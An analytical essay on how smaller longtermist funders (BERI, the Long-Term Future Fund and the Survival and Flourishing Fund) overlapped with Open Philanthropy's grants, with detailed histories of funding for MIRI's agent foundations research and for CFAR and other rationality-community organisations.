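Two inclusions are more debatable. The $200,000 grant to the research organisation Rethink Priorities in Open Philanthropy's database was for work on farm animals, while the LTFF funded its work on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy funded SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented teenagers, through CFAR. Neither inclusion changes the results much. Without Rethink Priorities, the LTFF's overlap would be about two percentage points lower and SFF's would hardly change.

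| | BERI grants programme, September 2017 to March 2018 | LTFF, March 2017 to April 2021 | SFF, 2019 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $1.38m | $5.89m | $27.68m |
| Shared dollars, named organisations only | $1.25m (91%) | $1.77m (30%) | $8.37m (30%) |
| Shared dollars, with LessWrong and AI Impacts added | $1.35m (98%) | $1.84m (31%) | $11.46m (41%) |
| Shared recipients, named organisations only | 3 of 5 (60%) | 10 of about 95 (11%) | 11 of 58 (19%) |
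| Shared recipients, with LessWrong and AI Impacts added | 4 of 5 (80%) | 11 of about 95 (12%) | 13 of 58 (22%) |

These overlap figures are minimums, because finding more Open Philanthropy grants would raise them. The Center on Long-Term Risk alone accounts for more than 4% of SFF's total, so one missed grant can matter. The LTFF's recipient count is approximate because an anonymous grantee may also appear under their own name. The LTFF column also omits most of the fund's 2021 spending, which its managers expected to total $3 million to $8 million, up from $1.4 million in 2020.

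BERI's early grants seem to overlap the most with Open Philanthropy's. Only $25,000, for events run by an association of AI researchers, went outside Open Philanthropy's known grantees and their projects. But this covers only seven months and a few large recipients, and the programme ran until 2019. MIRI's and CFAR's later totals suggest that the pattern continued, but without the later grants to smaller recipients, any percentage for the whole programme would be unreliable.

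Measured by dollars, the LTFF and SFF appear to overlap equally with Open Philanthropy, but this is a coincidence. Almost nine in ten LTFF recipients had no known Open Philanthropy grant, but most of them received small sums from the fund. A disproportionate share of the LTFF's large grants to organisations that Open Philanthropy also funded came from one round.

### The LTFF's July 2018 round

The LTFF made no grants for more than a year after the grant to BERI. Then Nick Beckstead, who managed the fund while working at Open Philanthropy, paid out all its remaining money shortly before he stepped down as the fund's manager.

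| Recipient | LTFF grant | Share of round |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 | 53% |
| CFAR | $174,021 | 19% |
| CEA | $162,537 | 18% |
| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 | 10% |
| Total | $917,002 | 100% |

All four were Open Philanthropy grantees, so the overlap is 100% by either measure. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) refers readers to what Open Philanthropy had already published about the organisations instead of making a separate case for them.

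Beckstead suggested a less ordinary use for the money, saving staff time through, for instance, better electronics or childcare. He thought these organisations were much less short of funds than they used to be. MIRI (2018) similarly described its share as money for efficiency and productivity. Grants were roughly proportional to staff numbers, with extra for MIRI because donors had shown more interest in the long-term fund than in its sister fund for the effective altruism community. Beckstead left out university groups because of the rules on how they could spend money.

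So the round is poor evidence about how the LTFF looked for projects, since Beckstead was closing an account by himself rather than looking for new ones. But it makes up 52% of all the dollars the LTFF is known to have given to shared recipients up to April 2021. Without it, the fund's overlap falls from 30% to 17%.

A new team of managers ran the next round and took applications.

| LTFF round | Total paid | To known Open Philanthropy grantees | Overlap by dollars | Overlap by count |
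|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | $917,002 | $917,002 | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| November 2018 | $95,500 | $50,000 | 52% | 2 of 5 |
| April 2019 | $875,150 | $250,000 | 29% | 3 of 21 |
| August 2019 | $415,697 | $0 | 0% | 0 of 13 |
| November 2019 | $466,000 | $0 | 0% | 0 of 15 |
| March 2020 | $552,900 | $268,200 | 49% | 3 of 12 |
| July 2020 | $328,000 | $75,000 | 23% | 1 of 8 |
| November 2020 | $355,497 | $0 | 0% | 0 of 10 |
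| May 2021 | $1,650,795 | $193,000 | 12% | 4 of 27 |

*Regular rounds, under the names the fund gave them. AI Impacts, which received $75,000 in July 2020, does not count as shared here.*

In November 2018 the managers gave $40,000 to MIRI, $10,000 to Ought, and the rest to a summer school, a forecasting community and an informal conference on AI safety. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) mentions more than 50 applications from smaller projects. The managers would have liked to fund about $250,000 worth of these, but they had about $120,000 and not enough time to examine every application that looked promising. The report's heading gives the number of grantees as four, but the text describes five, so the text is the better source for a count.

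By April 2019 the managers had far more money, partly because of that year's unexpected donation. CFAR received $150,000, and MIRI and Ought received $50,000 each. The other 18 recipients shared $625,150. Overlap with Open Philanthropy had fallen from 100% to 52% and then 29%, and it was zero in the next two rounds. It rose again in March 2020, when almost half of the money went to MIRI, 80,000 Hours and Rethink Priorities.

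In November 2018, the new managers guessed that the best split of their money might be about 40% for smaller projects and 60% for established organisations. From then until April 2021, known Open Philanthropy grantees received about 17% of it. "Established" and "funded by Open Philanthropy" don't mean quite the same thing, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the managers found more good small projects than they had expected, or came to value them more.

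### How the answer changes with the definition

The choice of recipient matters most for SFF, because so many of its grants went to projects inside other charities.

| What counts as a match | Shared SFF dollars | Share of dollars | Share of recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy funded the named organisation | $8.37m | 30% | 19% |
| Also LessWrong and AI Impacts, under CFAR and MIRI | $11.46m | 41% | 22% |
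| Also projects that received SFF money through CEA | $16.26m | 59% | 31% |
| Also Critch's and Krueger's research and a Cambridge research centre, because Open Philanthropy funded work at the same universities | $18.42m | 67% | 36% |

The last two rows overstate the overlap. CEA received money for Alpenglow, the LTFF and several others because it was convenient for them, so a grant to CEA doesn't show that Open Philanthropy wanted to support any of them. The problem is worse for universities. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists an April 2021 grant to the University of Cambridge for machine learning research, which doesn't show what Open Philanthropy thought of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A careless analyst might well produce these rows by automatically matching grants on the receiving institution.

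The second row is arguable. LessWrong's staff and purpose were largely separate from those of CFAR's workshops, and Open Philanthropy could have liked one without liking the other. But anyone who investigated CFAR would have known about LessWrong, so Open Philanthropy had not overlooked it. A range of 30% to 41% seems fair for SFF, with most of the uncertainty due to LessWrong.

The test could also require the grants to be close in time. Open Philanthropy might have supported an organisation years ago and then lost interest, and a later grant from SFF would then be closer to disagreement than to overlap. If a match requires an Open Philanthropy grant in the previous two years, MIRI, CFAR and CEA clearly pass in the LTFF's July 2018 round. MIRI's three-year grant was from 2017, CFAR's was from January 2018, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates a grant of $2,688,000 for CEA to June 2018.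 At least 90% of the round's money would still count as overlap.

Whether two grants meet the two-year rule can depend on which date is used. Open Philanthropy's last listed grant to Ought before 2022 was in January 2020, and SFF recommended $542,000 for Ought in the second half of 2021. The SFF grant falls just within two years by its recommendation date, but it wouldn't by its payment date if the money arrived in February 2022. The rule can also miss overlap when grants are long, because an organisation can still be spending a three-year award after the two years have passed.

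A stricter rule would count an overlap only when both funders covered a similar share of the recipient's budget. Since the budget is the same for both, this means comparing the dollars each gave in a given year. Suppose the smaller grant must be at least half the larger one. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, and the LTFF's grant was 39% of that annual amount. For CFAR, the LTFF's grant was 17% of Open Philanthropy's $1 million, or 35% if CFAR spread the larger grant over two years. For CEA, it was 6%. None of these three meets the threshold, and only 80,000 Hours still could, so the round's overlap falls from 100% to at most 10%.

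| Rule for a match | Overlap of the July 2018 round, by dollars |
|---|---|
| Any Open Philanthropy grant before the end of 2021 | 100% |
| An Open Philanthropy grant in the previous two years | at least 90% |
| A similar share of the recipient's budget | at most 10% |

The budget rule is better for identifying who kept an organisation going than whose choices were original, so it would be unreasonable to conclude from the 10% that Beckstead's grants took a new direction. A match on any past grant is the most useful of the three for finding out whether smaller funders backed work that Open Philanthropy avoided, as long as one checks large recipients for signs that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding them.

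### Matches that aren't following, and gaps that aren't refusals

Even complete overlap in recipients doesn't show that the smaller funder copied the larger one. BERI and SERI both count towards overlap, but the LTFF funded BERI four months before Open Philanthropy did, and SFF recommended $125,000 for SERI in its round in the second half of 2020, before Open Philanthropy supported the group in January 2021. Grants made only weeks or a few months apart could also be independent decisions based on the same application.

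Open Philanthropy's support for an organisation was sometimes a reason for another funder to give, even if that funder didn't agree with everything Open Philanthropy did. The LTFF's managers gave Ought $50,000 in April 2019 because they liked its approach, but also because nearly all its income came from two sources and it wanted more sources. They had made a smaller grant in the previous round, partly to show applicants what sort of organisation they liked. The managers could have had either of these further reasons for funding an organisation Open Philanthropy already knew, and neither quite amounts to following Open Philanthropy's lead.

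The unmatched recipients are harder to interpret, and there are many more of them. Open Philanthropy may have refused a project, never heard of it, thought it too small to be worth a week of a programme officer's time, or funded it under an entry without the recipient's name.

The LTFF's managers faced a version of this problem with doctoral students. Gleave was often reluctant to fund them because most good candidates could get money elsewhere, so those who applied to the fund were disproportionately people others had rejected. Amon Elders, an applicant in the 2021 round, was an exception. Brexit had made Elders ineligible for most British funding, and the remaining sources had early deadlines that would have delayed the doctorate by a year. Elders had offers from Oxford and Cambridge, among others, and the LTFF gave $250,000, the largest grant in the round. A list of Elders's other funders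 would have been nearly empty, mainly because of eligibility rules and deadlines rather than anyone's opinion of the work.

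## Who paid for agent foundations research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy published a long and mostly unfavourable assessment of agent foundations research, most of which came from MIRI. Outsiders can usually only guess what Open Philanthropy's staff thought of projects it didn't fund. If the smaller funders backed work that Open Philanthropy knew about and would not pay for, MIRI should therefore be one of the clearest cases.

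### What the research tries to do

Agent foundations researchers study how an ideal reasoner would think and decide. They hope a good enough theory would let people understand an advanced AI before building it.

Much of the work concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things a reasoner could in principle work out. For example, a person with no time to calculate the trillionth decimal digit of the square root of 2 should presumably say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. But standard probability theory gives probability 1 to whatever follows from the axioms and 0 to whatever contradicts them, so it doesn't allow an answer of 10%. A real machine would have to make similar guesses about other programs, perhaps including its own successors, because it couldn't run them in full beforehand.

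MIRI's best-known answer is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues worked out in 2016. It treats probabilities as prices in a market that has a contract for every mathematical statement. Each contract pays $1 if its statement is true. Each day a program proves a few more theorems, the market sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds consistent with what the program has proved by each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can exploit.

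Suppose a market charged 30 cents for any contract that pays $1 if a particular digit of the square root of 2 is a 7. As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader who sold these contracts would pay out 10 cents on average and keep 20. By starting small and waiting for earlier digits to be calculated, the trader could limit the risk and go on earning that profit forever. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents, long before anyone calculates the digits in question. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices, but far too slowly for practical use, so the result is a theory of good reasoning.

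### The review of 2016

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent years mainly explaining the dangers of AI. It turned to full-time technical research in 2013. The research didn't fit neatly into any academic field, and Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people who were clearly qualified to judge it, so its staff organised a fairly elaborate review. Nick Beckstead, who later managed the LTFF, led the review.

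MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought especially noteworthy. One, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that can reason reliably about programs like itself. The others were about logical uncertainty, and included logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, to show what one more hire might contribute. This also avoided older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

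The four advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. According to Open Philanthropy, two of them reviewed each of the four written works. It also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. None of these eight assessed logical induction, because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and whether it would make AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

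The advisers mostly thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was more impressed, and thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers judged that the combined output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would get considerably more done.

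The advisers also generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the solutions were especially unlikely to help if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Deep learning engineers train large neural networks on data instead of deriving them from a theory of ideal reasoning, so theorems about ideal reasoners may not apply to those networks. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance particularly tentative, and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable.

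Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's roughly $2 million annual budget.

### Why it paid anything

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose an amount to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to meet all of its needs. The amount was similar to what it expected to give strong academic researchers in the same area.

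Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because it doubted its own assessment of the research. Christiano had thought about the problems MIRI studied for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about its work, perhaps because he understood it better. If the critics were wrong, the research could be very valuable. Traditional sources were also unlikely to fund it.

Open Philanthropy also wanted intellectual diversity. MIRI's researchers thought catastrophe unusually likely and were pessimistic about finding safety measures that would work in general. Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some people in the field to focus on how the standard approaches could go wrong. It didn't expect a grant to pull many researchers away from places where they would do more good, such as the leading AI companies.

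Open Philanthropy also had reasons to fund MIRI that had little to do with the mathematics. MIRI had written about the problem of giving an AI the right values since at least 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and it had given substantial early support to CFAR and to SPARC, the summer programme. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's senior staff deserved some payment for the large amount of time they had spent on the review. But it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

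MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative but called the reviewers' points reasonable, meaning that it either agreed with them or thought the disagreement would take a longer conversation to settle. But two of the papers that the reviewers considered unimportant had led directly to logical induction. MIRI thought this showed that the papers were steps in the right direction, and that either it had explained them badly or their importance was hard to see from the papers alone.

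MIRI had also predicted, though with low confidence, that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it was making progress. If that was right, their lack of enthusiasm was only weak evidence that it wasn't. This defence is awkward, because an organisation making no progress could say the same. The more concrete problem was that the outside reviewers had judged MIRI on work that leaned towards its newer researchers, and hadn't seen the result MIRI thought most impressive.

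### One enthusiastic reader

Open Philanthropy had warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. It got that case within about a year, from a single review.

The reviewer, a very highly regarded machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety, was very positive about logical induction. Open Philanthropy had found no comparable researcher who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before, and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. By then it had also made more grants for AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

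Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought there was a much better case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". These views are consistent, because research with a 95% chance of coming to nothing is still worth funding if success would be worth more than 20 times as much as the best alternative.

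Whether one enthusiastic review should have counted for so much depends on how rare enthusiasm was. A reviewer might have a 10% chance of being enthusiastic if MIRI is making real progress, and a 1% chance if it isn't. Each unimpressed reviewer would then lower the odds of real progress by about 9%, and eight would roughly halve them, while one enthusiast would multiply them by ten. With these invented numbers, Open Philanthropy's reversal looks sensible. It looks less sensible if Open Philanthropy would have kept asking people until someone liked the work, or if an interest in AI safety made a researcher much more likely to be generous.

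The next two general grants raised Open Philanthropy's yearly support again. In 2019 it awarded $2,112,500 over two years on top of the 2017 grant, then added $540,000 in November, bringing the new grant to $2,652,500. In 2020 it awarded $7,703,750, also over two years. The committee that averaged its members' allocations set both amounts. For both grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as it had before.

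Open Philanthropy's yearly support for MIRI grew without any published change in its view of the research. Most of the growth came from MIRI's expansion. MIRI (2020) put Open Philanthropy's support at $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, including the second half of the 2019 grant, and expected this to cover about 60% of its budget. That implies a budget of around $7.3 million a year, compared with perhaps $2.5 million when Open Philanthropy first aimed to cover half. Covering half of the larger budget would have taken about $3.65 million a year, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the increase in support. The rest came from raising the share from about 50% to about 60%.

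### The co-donor who never paid

When MIRI announced the 2020 grant, it attributed $1.46 million of it to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Delo had agreed to give Open Philanthropy around $5 million a year at first for its longtermist grants. If he had paid the $1.46 million, nearly a fifth of MIRI's largest grant would have come from someone other than Open Philanthropy's usual funders.

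Open Philanthropy ended the partnership after Delo faced legal charges. It has since said that it never received any money from Delo and that Moskovitz and Tuna supplied all the funds for the grants concerned. MIRI received the full amount.

One of the databases still reflects the cancelled plan. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists the grant at $6,243,750, which is exactly $1.46 million too low. Anyone who relied on that entry would understate Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI by about a tenth and might look for another donor to explain the difference.

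### What the four funders gave MIRI

| Year of award | Open Philanthropy | BERI | LTFF | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | $200,000 | – | – |
| 2018 | $150,000 | – | $528,994 | – |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | $600,000 | $50,000 | – |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $883,000 |
| Total | $14,756,250 | $1,100,000 | $678,994 | $883,000 |

*Multi-year grants appear in full in the year of the award.*

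General support makes up $14.6 million of Open Philanthropy's total. The remaining $150,000, from 2018, paid for stipends and guidance for programmers and other technical people who wanted to move into AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI expected each transition to take three to six months.

These figures agree closely with MIRI's own accounts. In November 2021, MIRI credited Open Philanthropy with $14,758,050, BERI with $1,101,000 and the LTFF with $678,994. The first two amounts are within $2,000 of the table's totals and the third matches exactly, so the table is unlikely to be missing a sizeable grant from any of these funders. SFF's total is less certain because it comes from SFF's combined list, which omits Tallinn's personal grants from late 2019, and because MIRI's accounts for 2021 had no separate line for SFF.

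The three smaller funders gave MIRI about $2.66 million between them. Open Philanthropy gave about five and a half times as much and was the first of the four to fund MIRI. But BERI's first grant, of $100,000, suggests some independent judgement, because BERI announced it in September 2017, when Open Philanthropy's only published opinion was still the sceptical one from 2016. Open Philanthropy awarded more than $3.7 million a month later.

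Because Open Philanthropy was so much bigger than the other funders, the share of each funder's money that went to MIRI is also a useful comparison. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about 4% of its estimated spending on AI risk, biosecurity and the longtermist community from 2017 to 2021. SFF gave MIRI about 3% of its money. The LTFF gave MIRI nearly 12% of its money up to April 2021, but 72% of the LTFF's money for MIRI came from Beckstead's round in July 2018. The managers who took over from Beckstead gave MIRI $190,000, or about 4% of what they spent. BERI was the only one of the three smaller funders that clearly favoured MIRI more than Open Philanthropy did. MIRI was BERI's second-largest known grantee after CFAR, excluding BERI's transfer to SFF.

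Beckstead's grant is hard to count as an independent assessment of MIRI, since he had led the 2016 review and relied on Open Philanthropy's write-ups to explain the grant.

The later managers independently reached a view much like Open Philanthropy's. In November 2018 they called MIRI's research "one promising approach" and gave $40,000, with little further explanation. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the $50,000 grant of April 2019, was confused about how much good more money for MIRI would do. If a few organisations do most of the good, donors should give the best ones more. But it's hard to tell which ones are best, funding several can help a funder find out, and an organisation with too much money may hire too fast or lose its focus.

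In EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020), Helen Toner explained a $100,000 grant to MIRI. She found MIRI hard to evaluate because its work didn't fit an existing discipline, the case for it rested on guesses about how AI would develop, and MIRI had decided to keep much of its research private. She recommended the grant because of the team's track record, some good recent hires, and signs that respected outsiders rated the work highly. Her main example was that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted one of MIRI's papers on decision theory. Neither EA Funds nor Open Philanthropy felt able to judge the research by itself, and Open Philanthropy had also relied partly on a respected outsider's favourable opinion to justify its 2017 grant.

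SFF's listed grants to MIRI up to the end of 2021 were all made in 2020. Of that money, $20,000 came from SFF's own account, $40,000 from McCaleb and the other $823,000 from Tallinn. Tallinn was also the main funder of BERI's grants programme, so most of the $2.66 million from the three smaller funders originally came from him.

Cryptocurrency donors did more than the smaller longtermist funders to reduce MIRI's dependence on Open Philanthropy. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given MIRI $5.4 million by November 2021, about twice as much as BERI, the LTFF and SFF combined. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, ahead of Open Philanthropy among its largest contributors. If the list runs from largest to smallest, most of that donor's money must have arrived in 2021, because the 2018 gift was only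 about $1 million. Open Philanthropy was MIRI's main institutional funder in this period, but it may no longer have been the largest donor by the end of 2021.

### Researchers outside MIRI

The LTFF differed more from Open Philanthropy in its grants to individuals. In its April 2019 and May 2021 rounds, it paid at least six people outside MIRI to work on agent foundations or closely related problems.

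| Researcher | Round | Grant | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | April 2019 | $30,000 | Limiting an AI's side effects and keeping it open to correction |
| David Girardo | April 2019 | $30,000 | Basic concepts for describing layered abstractions |
| Nikhil Kunapuli | April 2019 | $30,000 | Lessons for AI safety from robust biological systems |
| Anand Srinivasan | April 2019 | $30,000 | Proving what a given AI system can and can't represent |
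| John Wentworth | May 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis |
| Adam Shimi | May 2021 | $60,000 | A year of research, including what it means for a system to have goals |
| Alex Turner | May 2021 | $30,000 | A formal account of avoiding side effects |

These grants total $245,000, more than the $190,000 that the same group of managers gave MIRI. The comparison depends on what counts as agent foundations. Turner described his thesis as "Limited Agent Foundations", but the problems he planned to work on came from MIRI's machine learning agenda, and Kunapuli drew on ecology and evolution. Without the grants to Turner and Kunapuli, the total is $155,000, less than the managers gave MIRI.

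Turner was a third-year doctoral student who taught to pay his way and wanted time for research. In a standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Turner wanted a definition of "impact" under which such an AI would make a few thousand paperclips and stop. His method penalised an AI for changing its ability to achieve other goals. Habryka recommended the grant despite doubts about the research, and warned readers not to take it as an endorsement of the direction. He relied partly on researchers he trusted, and was impressed that Turner had read through many mathematics textbooks, reviewed them in public, started on open problems early, and quickly contributed something new. Like Open Philanthropy in 2016, Habryka funded research he doubted because he valued other things about the recipient.

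Alex Zhu, then another of the fund's managers, recommended the grants to Girardo, Kunapuli and Srinivasan. All three were doing what the fund called "deconfusion" research, which tries to make vague ideas precise enough to reason about. Srinivasan, for instance, started from the observation that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can only represent positions and sequences of moves, so it cannot represent a plan to seize power. He wanted to be able to prove such limits for more powerful systems, where intuition might fail. For all three grants, Zhu cited promising research directions and instructive conversations. He also disclosed that he and Srinivasan had founded a company together.

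The managers had more evidence to consider in 2021. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly that some ways of summarizing the world are more natural than others, so very different minds will end up with similar concepts. If this is true, an AI might learn what people mean by "tree" or "harm" without anyone having to define it. EA Funds reported that four of the six managers gave Wentworth's application the highest possible score, one scored it lower, and one didn't score it. The managers thought his earlier work had influenced leading AI safety researchers.

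Shimi had a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing and wanted to move into AI safety. Adam Gleave liked a literature review Shimi had written on goal-directedness. He doubted that anyone would find a universally accepted definition of the term, but thought that trying would expose hidden assumptions. Gleave usually set a high bar for people working alone, but he made an exception because Shimi had research experience, was looking for a permanent job during the pandemic, and had a mentor for about an hour a week. His main worry was that other researchers had cited Shimi's earlier work only six times.

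MIRI was closely involved in several of these grants. Its researchers were to assess the work of Girardo, Kunapuli and Srinivasan, and a MIRI researcher had recommended Girardo. Shimi's mentor, Evan Hubinger, worked at MIRI and was a guest manager at the LTFF that round, though he stayed out of the decision on Shimi. The LTFF funded people whom Open Philanthropy probably would not have funded directly, but it relied partly on the judgement of MIRI, which Open Philanthropy largely funded.

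Open Philanthropy could also fund individuals through MIRI, as it did with the 2018 stipends. Its smallest grant to MIRI was $150,000, while the seven LTFF grants averaged $35,000, so these six people are probably missing from Open Philanthropy's known grantees because their projects were small rather than because it objected to the subject. SFF, which required individuals to have a charity as sponsor, mostly supported mathematical work on the edge of this field through small organisations such as the Median Group and the Topos Institute.

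### Whether Open Philanthropy avoided the work

The claim that Open Philanthropy avoided agent foundations research is partly true for 2016. It examined the research at length, doubted its value, and declined to fund the expansion MIRI wanted, though it still gave MIRI $500,000. By 2020, its annual support was almost three times the $1.5 million it had earlier refused.

Open Philanthropy was arguably paying for MIRI as an organization, not for agent foundations. Several of its reasons for funding MIRI, such as MIRI's early warnings about AI, would have applied whatever mathematics MIRI did. MIRI also started a machine learning agenda in 2016, and because it later kept much of its research private, outsiders can't work out how much of the money went to agent foundations. The $14.6 million is therefore an upper limit on Open Philanthropy's general support for that work at MIRI.

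The argument that Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI don't count as support for agent foundations has two weaknesses. Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support for MIRI largely because of a review of logical induction, which is agent foundations research, and it let MIRI spend the money on more of that research. The smaller funders' money for MIRI was also mostly unrestricted, so if Open Philanthropy's grants don't count, most of theirs don't either.

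Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI later declined. By 2026, MIRI credited it with $15.9 million in total, only about $1.2 million more than in November 2021. The decline isn't good evidence that Open Philanthropy had returned to its earlier view, because MIRI may have needed its support less after the large cryptocurrency gifts. In 2025 and 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants for Wentworth and for newer agent foundations groups such as Dovetail and the Agent Foundations Field Network. Tallinn funded the grants in 2025, and Moskovitz joined him in 2026.

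## Who paid for rationality-community organisations

Open Philanthropy could ask professors to review MIRI's papers, but it had no comparable way to check the rationality community's organisations, which run workshops, summer camps, a website and meeting places. If Open Philanthropy was too cautious for this sort of work, we would expect the smaller funders to have supplied most of the money and usually to have given first.

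### What the organisations do, and why a funder might hesitate

CFAR's reasoning workshops aim to give people better mental habits. By late 2021, the team that had rebuilt the LessWrong forum as LessWrong 2.0 was raising money as Lightcone Infrastructure, which also ran offices.

Mathematically gifted teenagers can attend the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) or its counterpart, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR). The Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub (REACH) was a meeting place.

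A donor who wants to reduce existential risk might hesitate to fund any of these organisations because the benefits are so indirect. A workshop helps only if it leads people to reason differently, choose different work as a result, and do that work well. Many participants may have been heading for the same careers anyway, so a list of successful alumni is weak evidence that the workshop made a difference.

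The summer programmes raise a further worry because they introduce teenagers to ideas that could change what they do with their lives. Oliver Habryka of the LTFF was enthusiastic about such programmes but thought the adults running them had to respect students' autonomy and avoid social pressure they might not yet know how to resist. The community is also small, so the people judging an application often know the applicant.

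### CFAR

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $1,035,000 | General support for two years |
| December 2017 | BERI | $100,000 | Not specified |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | General support for two years |
| January 2018 | BERI | $800,000 | Help with buying a venue |
| July 2018 | LTFF | $174,021 | Mainly saving staff time |
| April 2019 | LTFF | $150,000 | Unrestricted |
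| 2019, third quarter | SFF | $110,000 | General support |
| 2019, fourth quarter | SFF | $150,000 | General support |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $375,000 | General support |
| 2020, second half | SFF | $254,000 | General support |
| 2021, first half | SFF | $1,207,000 | General support |

*Grants for SPARC and LessWrong are left out. The figures for SFF in late 2019 and for BERI after April 2018 are incomplete.*

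Open Philanthropy funded CFAR before any of the other three funders existed. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* describes the 2016 grant as one of a few grants that Open Philanthropy expected to make to effective altruist organisations that year.

Open Philanthropy funded CFAR mainly because it believed CFAR's workshops introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their connection to it, rather than to promote rationality for its own sake. CFAR also wanted to bring more talented people into work on AI risk, which Open Philanthropy was already funding.

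Nick Beckstead investigated Open Philanthropy's January 2018 renewal of its support for CFAR. By then CFAR had largely met its targets for improving as an organisation. Open Philanthropy planned to judge the new grant mainly by whether CFAR produced adequate evidence that its programmes led people to better careers. Beckstead also made the LTFF's grant to CFAR six months later, so the two grants reflect one person's opinion.

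The third grant, in February 2020, was for $375,000 in total, down from at least $500,000 a year for the earlier grants. Claire Zabel investigated the 2020 grant, and Open Philanthropy again wrote that it valued the workshops mainly for bringing people into effective altruism. Open Philanthropy lists no general support for CFAR after that, though it gave CFAR $700,000 for SPARC in 2022.

The evidence about careers may have disappointed Open Philanthropy. But the pandemic stopped most in-person events within weeks of the 2020 grant, so the lack of another grant in 2020 or 2021 is weak evidence of a low opinion of CFAR. The smaller CFAR grant is also hard to see as a retreat from the rationality community, because Open Philanthropy made its first grant to LessWrong only two months later, and Zabel investigated both.

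BERI gave CFAR $800,000 for a venue, while Open Philanthropy gave it general support. Small charities don't usually ask for a building, and CFAR would still have this one if its income fell.

In explaining the LTFF's April 2019 grant to CFAR, Habryka said that introductory workshops were probably one of CFAR's best ways to have a large impact, but that its staff weren't very interested in running more of them or improving them. Some of the best staff had left, and CFAR was struggling to attract others.

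Habryka recommended $150,000 anyway. He thought CFAR had successfully recruited and trained people and had given the community a sound basis for thinking clearly. CFAR had not run a fundraiser the previous autumn, a decision he agreed with, and he didn't want a shortage of money to force it into drastic action before the LTFF's next round.

One reader asked why the LTFF would give CFAR so much, without conditions, when the fund's own manager had such doubts about the organisation. The reader suggested that a smaller grant might push CFAR towards surviving on workshop fees. Another reader objected that CFAR needed to be able to offer free places to influential AI researchers who had no interest in the community.

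Habryka had considered attaching conditions but decided against it. He thought that changes that look easy from outside are often hard for good reasons, and that a grantee with conditions to meet has an incentive to do the minimum. He also thought that whatever had made CFAR valuable was still working. The first reader suspected that this was the deciding point, and Habryka agreed. If CFAR's past success had depended on staff who had since left, its record was a poor guide to what another $150,000 would achieve.

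Open Philanthropy had asked CFAR for evidence, whereas Habryka relied more on what he already knew about it. He knew CFAR well because it provided operational support to LessWrong, where he worked, and this technically made him a CFAR employee. He disclosed this and explained that LessWrong hired and raised money separately. He felt free to criticise CFAR as an organisation, but a little less free to be harsh about individuals, because they worked one floor away from him.

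The Long-Term Future Fund's managers recommended $150,000 for CFAR in August 2019 but never paid it. The fund listed CFAR among the applicants that had found money elsewhere or changed their plans (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). SFF recommended $260,000 for CFAR in the second half of that year and may have been the other source, but this is only a guess from the dates.

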